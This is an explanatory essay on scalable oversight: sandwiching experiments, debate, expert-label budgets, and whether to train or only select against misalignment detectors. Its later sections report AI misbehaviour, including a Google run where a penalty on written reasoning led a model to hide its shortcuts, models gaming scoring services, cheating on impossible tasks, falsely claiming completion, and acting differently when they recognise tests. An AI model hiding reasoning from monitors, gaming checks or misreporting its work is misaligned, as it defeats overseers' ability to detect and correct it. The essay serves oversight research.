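The code team only wants a good classifier, so it can use its specialists' verdicts however it likes. Researchers who run sandwiching experiments have less freedom, because they want to know how well people could supervise a model without expert help.

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching experiments in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues carried out an early trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The model is "sandwiched" between non-experts, who have less of the relevant knowledge than it does, and experts, whose performance it doesn't reliably match. The non-experts try to get dependable work out of the model, and the experts then judge how far they succeeded.

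In an example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. They can question the model, compare its answers or train it, but they can't ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Once they are convinced that the model is reliable, experts review it, ideally by comparing it with a model trained under the experts' own supervision. If it falls short, the researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt without any expert feedback, because nobody may be able to give that feedback on a system that surpasses every expert.

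### What the experiments have found

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Their participants could chat with the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other had five minutes per question to answer questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. Everyone answered 100 questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter model and 100 without it.

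| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, voting together | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants may not have needed much skill to get these results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people could have done well just by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

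A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that participants either know an answer or pick one of the four options at random. They must then know the answers to 43% of the exam questions to be right 57.2% of the time. With plain prompting, the model was also right 57.2% of the time. If participants accept its answers on the other 57% of questions, and it is equally accurate on those, they score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, about 5 points too low, so those participants probably did more than defer. Deferring only works while people know things that the model doesn't, so it would be of little use in overseeing a much more capable system.

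Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 192 participants and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

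Debate has done better with human judges. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Initial accuracy was low partly because about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, did not help. When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

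*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for mixed results like these. In its setup, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

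In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering a long series of simple questions helps non-experts specify a website. A language model acting as the expert checked how many of the intended requirements the final document met. With GPT-5 writing the document, the share was 67%, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, as only one real non-expert took part, on ten cases.

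### How expert knowledge gets in early

In a sandwiching experiment, an expert label represents knowledge that people won't have in the real case. If researchers use it to improve their method, even without training on it, they can no longer claim that non-experts could have managed without expert help.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question to help them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People overseeing a superhuman system would not have that feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference, as accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues also used the answer keys to decide who counted as a non-expert, excluding one of the five participants in each group because that person did far better than the others without help. On the exam questions, for example,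 the excluded participant scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions make it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. Screening people on separate questions beforehand would avoid choosing them by their scores in the experiment itself.

Researchers can also use correct answers to choose prompts. Elasky and colleagues first gave the judge a prompt with several sceptical instructions, such as to treat the proposer's defence as biased. They then read transcripts in which the judge had overruled two debaters who agreed with each other, removed those instructions and had the judge decide the same problems again. The judge's score without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score with one hardly changed. This cut the measured benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 7.3, which they treat as the more reliable figure. A team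 that tuned the prompt for its own method and neglected the baseline could easily report twice the real gain.

The same problem arises in choosing checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues trained the model that questions the user, in one version using only the non-expert's feedback. They then tested the best-performing models. If they picked those models by how well the documents met the requirements, which they tracked during training, the expert's assessment helped choose the model even in the version that was supposed to do without it.

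Using expert labels only for selection also has a drawback. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, whether a method improved on its weak labels depended largely on using gold labels to select its configuration. A method that needs gold labels for this doesn't work without experts.

None of the sandwiching experiments seems to have counted the labels used in these ways. Mallen and Belrose came closer in their budget study, but their count was incomplete.

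### With no expert labels, or with exactly n

If an experiment tests what non-experts can achieve without expert labels, the researchers have to fix every choice, including the prompts, the stopping rule and the instructions to participants, before they see any expert verdict on the task. They can still practise on another task for which they have correct answers, provided that people would also have such a task in the real case. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practise this way in later work. Burns and colleagues were testing the same thing when they ruled out using gold labels to decide when to stop.

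Researchers can also measure what non-experts achieve with exactly n expert labels. This is just as reasonable, because people overseeing a very capable system may still be able to establish a few answers beyond doubt, perhaps after weeks of work on each. The non-experts can use the n labels for selection, training or both, as long as the researchers report n and count every label that influenced the method.

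The second question also covers some advice that seems to belong to a method without experts. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic is better than the judge on the target task before relying on debate. Confirming a 10-point advantage could take about 50 gold labels, so debate with this check is a method that uses about 50 expert labels, even if the judge never sees one.

Zhou and colleagues came close to testing both questions. Training on the non-expert's feedback raised the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding a reward from the expert raised it to 55.9%. But the expert was a language model that assessed documents throughout training, so the 55.9% came from plentiful expert labels rather than a fixed number. They also don't report a version trained on the expert's reward alone, which would show whether the non-expert still contributed anything. The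 search by Anthropic's automated researchers was even further from a fixed budget because its scoring was unlimited.

### What 600 expert labels cost

Suppose the code team turns its project into a sandwiching experiment. Programmers with no training in security label snippets with the large model's help, and the team trains a classifier on their labels. Security specialists audit 600 other snippets.

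The price of an expert label varies widely. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), each participant received a $100 gift card and a free dinner for reviewing 12 court cases. The gift card comes to a little over $8 a case, but these reviewers were inexperienced and spent at most ten minutes on each case. At that price, 600 labels would cost $5,000. Mallen and Belrose write that a label for the kind of problem they have in mind would really cost "orders of magnitude more" than $1. At $100 each, 600 labels would cost $60,000.

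Labels take even more expert time if each one needs more than one expert. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test kept only the labels in which the researchers had strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement between researchers of 77%.

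For tests with several possible answers, there may be a cheaper kind of label. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still know that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from labels that only rule out an answer. In the simplest case there are K options, and the expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If q is the share of questions on which the model gives the answer that the expert has ruled out, then

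accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

If each question has four options and the model is right 80% of the time, measuring its accuracy with labels that only rule out one wrong option takes 3.5 times as many labels as measuring it equally precisely with ordinary ones. Labels of this kind save money if each costs less than about 29% as much as an ordinary label. The code team gains nothing from them because its questions have two options, so ruling one out gives the answer.

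### Dividing the 600 labels

The team should start with the test set and ask how small a difference it needs to detect. This takes more labels than choosing the better of two classifiers, because a published claim should be unlikely to result from chance. With a conventional 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the number of labels is about

n = 7.84 × (d − Δ²)/Δ²

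where d is again the disagreement rate. If d is 20%, the test needs about 150 labels to detect a 10-point difference, 400 for 6.2 points and 620 for 5 points. Elasky and colleagues provide a check on these figures. In the two pairings where debate did not help, they could have detected a gain of about 3 to 5 points with more than 900 problems, which implies about 5 to 7 points with 400.

If a gain of 6 points would be worth knowing about, the team can seal 400 labels for the test and allow itself 200 for everything else. At $100 a label, the sealed set costs $40,000 and the allowance $20,000. The experiment could then run in this order:

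1. The non-experts develop their method without any expert labels, and the team freezes the resulting classifier.
2. The team opens the allowance and produces further classifiers using 25, 50, 100 and 200 of its labels, following a plan written in advance.
3. It trains baseline classifiers on the same expert labels without any help from the non-experts, with as much effort spent on tuning.
4. Someone outside the team scores all the frozen classifiers on the sealed labels, once.

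The order matters because a team that has already seen the allowance can't honestly claim to have developed a method without it. If the team changes its method because of the sealed results, the next version needs new test labels.

The team can test smaller amounts without collecting more labels by dividing the same 200 into eight sets of 25 or four sets of 50. Averaging the results across sets reduces the influence of a lucky or unlucky set. For each amount, the team can also produce one classifier using the labels only for selection and another using them only for training. This would supply the direct comparison missing from the published research.

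The table shows what the results might look like if the non-experts' labels were as useful for training as the small model's were in the earlier illustrations. The figures come from the same invented formulas.

| Expert labels used | Expert labels alone | Non-experts' labels, then expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no classifier | 79.0% |
| 25 | 60.0% | 80.7% |
| 50 | 68.2% | 81.6% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.8% |
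| 200 | 78.1% | 84.0% |

The first row covers the case with no expert labels, and the others show how many expert labels the non-experts save. With no expert labels, the non-experts do as well as about 240 expert labels would alone. With all 200, they reach an accuracy that would otherwise take about 1,200, which saves 1,000 labels, or $100,000 at the higher price, before subtracting the non-experts' pay. The 5.9-point difference in the last row is just below what the test can reliably detect, so the team would have about a 76% chance of detecting it.

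The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. If training on 200 expert labels alone gave 84%, the non-experts would have added nothing at that budget, even if their result was far better than an untrained model's. This is plausible because training on a small gold set has often matched weak supervision on easy tasks. The team should also include a baseline in which the non-experts label the snippets they are sure about and accept the model's answer on the rest. This takes some of the non-experts' time but no more expert labels.

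If the experiment measures people's own judgments instead of training a classifier, the number of participants may limit it more than the number of expert labels. One correct answer can be used to score any number of people, so Carro and colleagues could collect 507 human judgments on 100 pairs of claims. Even with that many judgments, the evidence for their 16-point improvement was only moderate (p = 0.028). Recchia and colleagues calculated that they needed 192 participants to have an 85% chance of detecting a small effect, while Bowman and colleagues had results from only four people on each task.

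### Does sealing labels waste them?

Keeping 400 labels out of training makes the classifier worse. In the illustration, training on all 600 would give 85.5% instead of 84.0%. A team that only wanted to find insecure code might well object to spending $40,000 on labels that don't improve its classifier.

But a sandwiching experiment trains a classifier in order to learn about a method. Without the sealed labels, the team would have a slightly better classifier but no trustworthy evidence that non-experts can supervise this kind of model. The team can still recover the 1.5 points after publishing the result, by training a final classifier on all 600 labels. It won't have a separate test of that classifier, but the measured 84% is probably a cautious estimate.

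The team can also get more out of the labels before then. It can test the classifier developed without expert labels on all 600, as long as it froze that classifier before seeing any of them. This reduces the standard error of the classifier's accuracy from 2.0 points to 1.7. For the other versions, the team could use cross-validation so that the same labels serve for both training and testing. This works if only the classifier learns from the expert labels. If the non-experts see them too, they can't forget them between rounds, so each round needs new people.

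If the set is much smaller, there may be too few labels to divide. With only 92 labels, as Baig and colleagues had, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, even if it used every label for testing. It would then do better to reserve all the labels for the final test and measure only what non-experts can achieve without them.

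## What changes when the student is better than the experts?

A sandwiching experiment depends on experts who can judge at the end whether the non-experts succeeded. Suppose the code team's model improves until it finds vulnerabilities that the specialists would miss. The specialists can still audit a short function reliably, but on a large program written by AI, their verdict may be worse than the model's. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. They argue that training directly on human feedback is not enough for such tasks, because people's approval doesn't show that an answer is correct.

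The team then needs another source of labels it can trust. It could label easier cases, wait for events to settle the hard ones, or spend weeks investigating a few hard ones with help from other models. In each case, the snippets with trustworthy labels will differ from the snippets that matter most.

### Labels from easier cases

Suppose the specialists label 200 short functions, but the team wants a classifier for whole programs. Training on the functions helps only if what the student learns from them also applies to programs. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions from the same field as models trained on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises that result but reports less encouraging results from its own experiments.

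They took the published scores of more than 4,000 language models on each of six sets of questions and used them to estimate how hard each question is for a model. In the formula they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

They sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The models did best on groups of similar difficulty to the one they had trained on, and the benefit shrank as the difference grew. When the difference was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

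The two studies may disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied partly on human measures such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found had little to do with difficulty for models. The length of the correct answer, for example, correlated with this difficulty at 0.56 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.28 in a set of exam questions. Some functions that specialists find easy may therefore be hard for the student, which would make them more useful for training than they look. But short functions also differ from whole programs in that their flaws rarely depend on code elsewhere.

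Selection makes a weaker demand. The student doesn't have to learn anything from the short functions, as long as the candidates that do well on them also do well on programs. Let ρ be the correlation between the candidates' true accuracies on the two kinds of code. If the accuracies are roughly normal and vary equally on both, then

expected gain on programs = ρ × expected gain on functions

In the earlier example with 20 candidates, selecting with 200 gold labels gained 2.9 points over a random pick. With ρ = 0.5, the gain on programs would be about 1.5 points. With ρ = 0 there would be no gain, however many functions the specialists labeled, and with a negative ρ selection would do worse than a random pick. ρ could be negative if most insecure short functions are insecure because they call notoriously unsafe functions, but few insecure programs are. Selection would then favour students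 that look for little besides those calls.

The team can't measure ρ without some labels for programs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz faced the same problem with image classifiers that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of image. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that a training method for this purpose is incomplete without a way of selecting models. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it did as well as the methods designed for unfamiliar data. More recently, in the production trial of Anthropic's automated researchers, a method that had scored well on public data gave no clear improvement on the company's own data.

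The easy labels can also train a judge, which then scores answers to the hard questions. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which models that score answers could generalise from easy problems to hard ones, even where models that produce answers did not. Similarly, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a trust network on easier mathematics problems and used it to filter a weak supervisor's answers to harder ones. One supervisor solved about 4% of the competition problems in the final test. Its student solved 10.9% before training, 19.6% after training on randomly chosen answers from the supervisor, 22.0% after training on answers that passed the filter, and 22.9% after training on correct answers.

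Across four pairs of supervisor and student, filtering recovered 89% to 93% of the improvement from correct answers, compared with 72% to 85% for random answers. This is the most hopeful evidence for labeling easier cases, although both sets contained mathematics problems with definite answers. Moving a judge trained on short functions to whole programs is a bigger change.

### Outcomes that arrive later

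Later events can settle questions that experts can't. Some code that looks secure today will turn out to be insecure when someone breaks into it, although the absence of a break-in doesn't prove that code is secure.

Suppose 10 of every 100 snippets are insecure and 3 of the 10 are discovered within a year. If the team labels the other 97 snippets secure, 7 of those labels are wrong. A perfect classifier, which flags all 10, agrees with 93% of the labels, while a classifier that flags only the 3 known cases agrees with 100%. Choosing the classifier that agrees most with the labels would therefore select the worse one, and training on the labels would teach the student to label as secure any snippet whose vulnerability attackers have not yet found.

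It would be safer to use only the discovered vulnerabilities as labels. The team could measure what share of them each classifier catches and have specialists check a sample of its other alarms. But attackers mostly look for familiar flaws in widely used programs, so the discovered cases are not a random sample of vulnerabilities. They are also a year old, while the AI systems that write the code keep changing. If a case became public before the student's pretraining data ended, that data may include it, so the team should test only on later discoveries.

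Waiting also means accepting the consequences of mistakes in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later results expose earlier errors. They argue that research on aligning very capable AI lacks this protection, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

### Long investigations with help from other models

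Specialists might settle a hard case in two weeks with help from other models that trace how data moves through the program and try to attack it. A working attack proves that the program is insecure, whether a person or a model wrote the attack. A verdict of "secure" usually means only that a long search found nothing.

Twenty investigations of this length would take 40 weeks of work. They would yield few labels to train on, but enough to check whether accuracy on easy cases carries over to hard ones. Suppose the classifier is right on 84% of short functions. It would have only about a 3% chance of getting 7 or more of the 20 programs wrong if it were equally accurate on programs, and a 75% chance if its accuracy on them were 60%. The check can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of 5 points. The team has to draw the 20 programs at random, and it can't drop those that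 the investigators fail to settle without saying so, because they are probably the hardest.

Models that help with an audit may also introduce mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to catch than human errors, and these also apply to AI-assisted audits. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models can also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. Models that share weights, training data or training methods are likely to make the same mistakes. If the assistant and the student come from the same family, both may overlook the same flaw, and the investigation would confirm the student's error.

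### When the labels themselves are wrong

If the specialists make mistakes independently of the student, selection mainly becomes noisier. As with weak validation labels, a 10% error rate shrinks the measured gap between two candidates by a fifth, so the team needs about 1.6 times as many labels to rank them as reliably. The team can also get more accurate labels by taking a majority vote among specialists. If three specialists are each wrong on 10% of snippets and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three rely on the same assistant and repeat its mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 10%, and their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

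Errors that the student shares are worse for both uses, but in different ways. Suppose the assistant always dismisses missing length checks, so that 20 of the 200 labels call such snippets secure. If some candidates also ignore missing checks, selection favours them. If every candidate recognises a missing check, all of them are marked wrong on the same 20 snippets and their ranking doesn't change. Selection can therefore pass on a mistake only if at least one candidate already makes it.

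Training on the same labels can create the mistake. The 20 wrong labels all err in the same direction and contradict the student's predictions. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the gold labels that contradicted the student changed it most, so training could give the student a blind spot that no candidate had before. Adding labels from another source doesn't necessarily help, because in the theory of Somerstep and colleagues, mixing two biased sources generally still leaves an error.

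### The argument for keeping a signal out of training

When nobody can supply correct labels, a team may fall back on a signal that only correlates with what the team cares about. One example is a misalignment detector, a test meant to reveal whether an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) argues that such a signal is useful for selection but nearly useless for training.

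He assumes that researchers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, and that each idea fails 90% of the time. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. It is also easy to fool, because any misaligned model it rejects would pass after a tiny change to the model's weights.

Suppose first that the researchers use the detector only at the end, discard any model that fails and try another idea. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of these pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of these also pass. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, and the researchers need between five and six attempts on average to get a model that passes.

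Now suppose the training itself penalizes models for failing the detector. A misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, so training will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. All 100 models then pass, but only 10 are aligned, so the chance of getting an aligned model falls from 50% to 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about what training is likely to do.

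He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works well on people who don't expect it, but if a poster announces a prize for translating the sentence, people who speak no French can look up the translation. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a paper on reading models' written reasoning, gives an older example. In 1902, the government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and people began to farm rats.

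Training on a correct expert label uses up that snippet as a test item, but the specialists' verdicts on new snippets are as informative as before. Training on a flawed signal, such as a detector's output, can also make the signal less informative on new cases, because the student may have learned where it fails. The argument for holding labels back is therefore strongest when the labels come from a monitor or from experts with systematic blind spots, and weakest when the labels are correct.

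### Replies to the argument

MacDermott answers the objection that his numbers are too generous. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, selection produces an aligned model 2% of the time.

Another objection, from a reader, is that the ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Researchers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass either way, so their chance of ending up with an aligned model is still 10%. They can do better by taking the failures into account. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 10%, and if it comes on the third, about 1%.

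The most detailed reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, starts from the same rule but lets training change both of its terms:

odds of alignment after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

Training on the signal lowers the first term. If it also makes more models aligned, it raises the second term and can improve the overall result. The first two rows below use MacDermott's numbers, and the others are invented.

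| Use of the detector | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training, with some effect | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Training, with a large effect | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the detector is worthless as a test, but the researchers are still better off. The reply suggests that this could happen if they train on the signal early, while the model is too weak to fool the detector, and if the values the model acquires at that stage persist. It also recommends using a good detector on trial runs to find out which training methods are bad, which wastes fewer full runs than discarding finished models. In the reply's hypothetical, each final run costs $10 billion. With MacDermott's numbers, three runs would have only a 45% chance of producing any model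 that passes.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also describes a use for training against detectors. If researchers can detect misalignment, they can study how to remove it by iterating against the detector or even training against it, which is more useful when the detector is harder to fool.

Another difficulty is that selecting among enough configurations is also optimization. MacDermott's calculation assumes that researchers stop at the first model to pass, but in practice they usually look for the highest score and use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Suppose one configuration in 1,000 produces a misaligned model with a perfect score, which would win or tie. The chance of getting at least one such model is 1% with 10 configurations and 63% with 1,000. Anthropic's automated researchers found ways to exploit the scoring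 service even though it gave them only scores, not gradients.

MacDermott accepts that a guided search can overfit, but says this is a much smaller problem in practice than training on the signal. That matches the evidence on ordinary test sets, where tuning inflated scores only slightly. This evidence may not apply to detectors, since a model on an image benchmark gains nothing by hiding its mistakes. His argument is therefore stronger for using a detector to choose among a few candidates than for using one in a long search for the best score.

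### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Google reported a case in which training did damage a signal. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* alongside a post by Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

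The model learned to write less about shortcuts but did not take fewer of them. According to a passage quoted in Vincent Cheng's LessWrong post (2026), the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. Anyone who had counted only those words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If shortcuts themselves rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

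In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that scored the model, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The result supports MacDermott's claim about training, although it comes from one small run, and most of the shortcuts were still visible to the monitor at the end. It doesn't test his claim about selection, because neither run used the signal only to choose among models.

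It also has limited bearing on expert labels. The penalty acted directly on the text that the monitor reads, so the easiest way to avoid it was to write something else. Training on a specialist's verdict about a piece of code rewards the student for judging the code correctly, and the student can't match a correct verdict by hiding its reasoning.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It does use their findings to close loopholes in its training environments. Mowshowitz thinks this has probably not put enough pressure on the written reasoning to make it much less useful, but suggests that indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring is getting harder.

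Training can also make a behavioural test harder to interpret without clearly invalidating it. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions such as lying or deliberately underperforming, as The Decoder reports in *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models also wrote more explicitly in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common, so the low rates may be partly due to the models recognising the test.

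### Rare, severe failures

So far, the code team has mostly cared about average accuracy. For a system more capable than its overseers, a single serious failure may matter more than thousands of ordinary mistakes. Suppose that one snippet in 1,000 would let an attacker take over the system, and that missing it does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary errors. A classifier that is right on 84% of snippets makes about 160 ordinary errors per 1,000. If it also misses the dangerous snippet, that miss accounts for more than 98% of the harm. Raising average accuracy to 86% while still missing that snippet would reduce the harm by only 0.2%.

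A small random gold set will usually contain no such snippet. If a failure has frequency f, the chance that n random labels include at least one is

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Random labels | Failure in 1 of 100 | Failure in 1 of 1,000 | Failure in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

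With 300 labels, there is a 74% chance that the team sees no example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 snippets. The team then has no example of it to train on and can't distinguish a classifier that always catches it from an otherwise identical one that never does. If a classifier makes no severe errors on 300 random snippets, the team can be 95% confident only that its severe error rate is below about 1%, which still allows for about 10,000 severe errors in a million snippets.

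The frequency can also depend heavily on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from earlier in 2026 in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of cases. A gold set drawn from ordinary, solvable tasks might have contained hardly any of this behaviour.

The team can find more failures by looking where they are likely. Suppose a detector flags 2% of snippets and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. About 4% of the flagged snippets are then dangerous, so 100 audits of flagged snippets would find four on average and at least one with 98% probability. The team can use the specialists' labels for these snippets to train the student or to see which candidates miss the dangerous ones. It can't use them to estimate overall accuracy unless it corrects for how it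 chose the snippets. The remaining fifth of the dangerous snippets are spread so thinly among the unflagged code that 100 random audits there would have about a 2% chance of finding one.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes another way to estimate how often rare failures occur. It assumes that a model usually reasons about an exploit before using it. Researchers write the beginning of such reasoning, let the model continue, and count how often it exploits the problem. They also measure how likely the model is to write that beginning on its own. If it writes the beginning once in 10,000 attempts and then exploits the problem 30% of the time, this route alone produces about 3 exploits in 100,000 attempts. A few hundred continuations are enough to estimate the 30%, whereas ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of attempts to find one exploit. The estimate misses exploits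 that the model reaches in other ways, and Google's result shows that training can make exploits without such reasoning more common.

### Dividing an oversight budget

Suppose the code team can do 300 ordinary audits and 20 long investigations. The ordinary audits cover only cases that specialists can judge, so the team should not use them all to raise average accuracy on those cases. It could train on 100, keep 100 random ones for the final test, and use 100 to look for severe failures in flagged snippets. In the earlier illustration, training on 200 instead of 100 would raise accuracy from 82.8% to 84.0%, a small gain compared with the harm from one severe failure.

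The 20 investigations are most useful for checking whether the classifier works on whole programs. If the classifier fails, the team can use those labels to choose among very different candidates, but it then needs new investigations to test the winner. Training on all 20 from the start would leave the team with no evidence about the cases that matter most.

The team needs to divide its detectors in a similar way. It can use one to find problems and improve its methods, and save another for a final check, keeping it out of training and selection. The second is useful only if it fails in different ways from the first. If both read the student's written reasoning, a student that stops mentioning its shortcuts will get past both. A detector that examines the code the student approves, or one that tries to attack that code, would be a better second detector.
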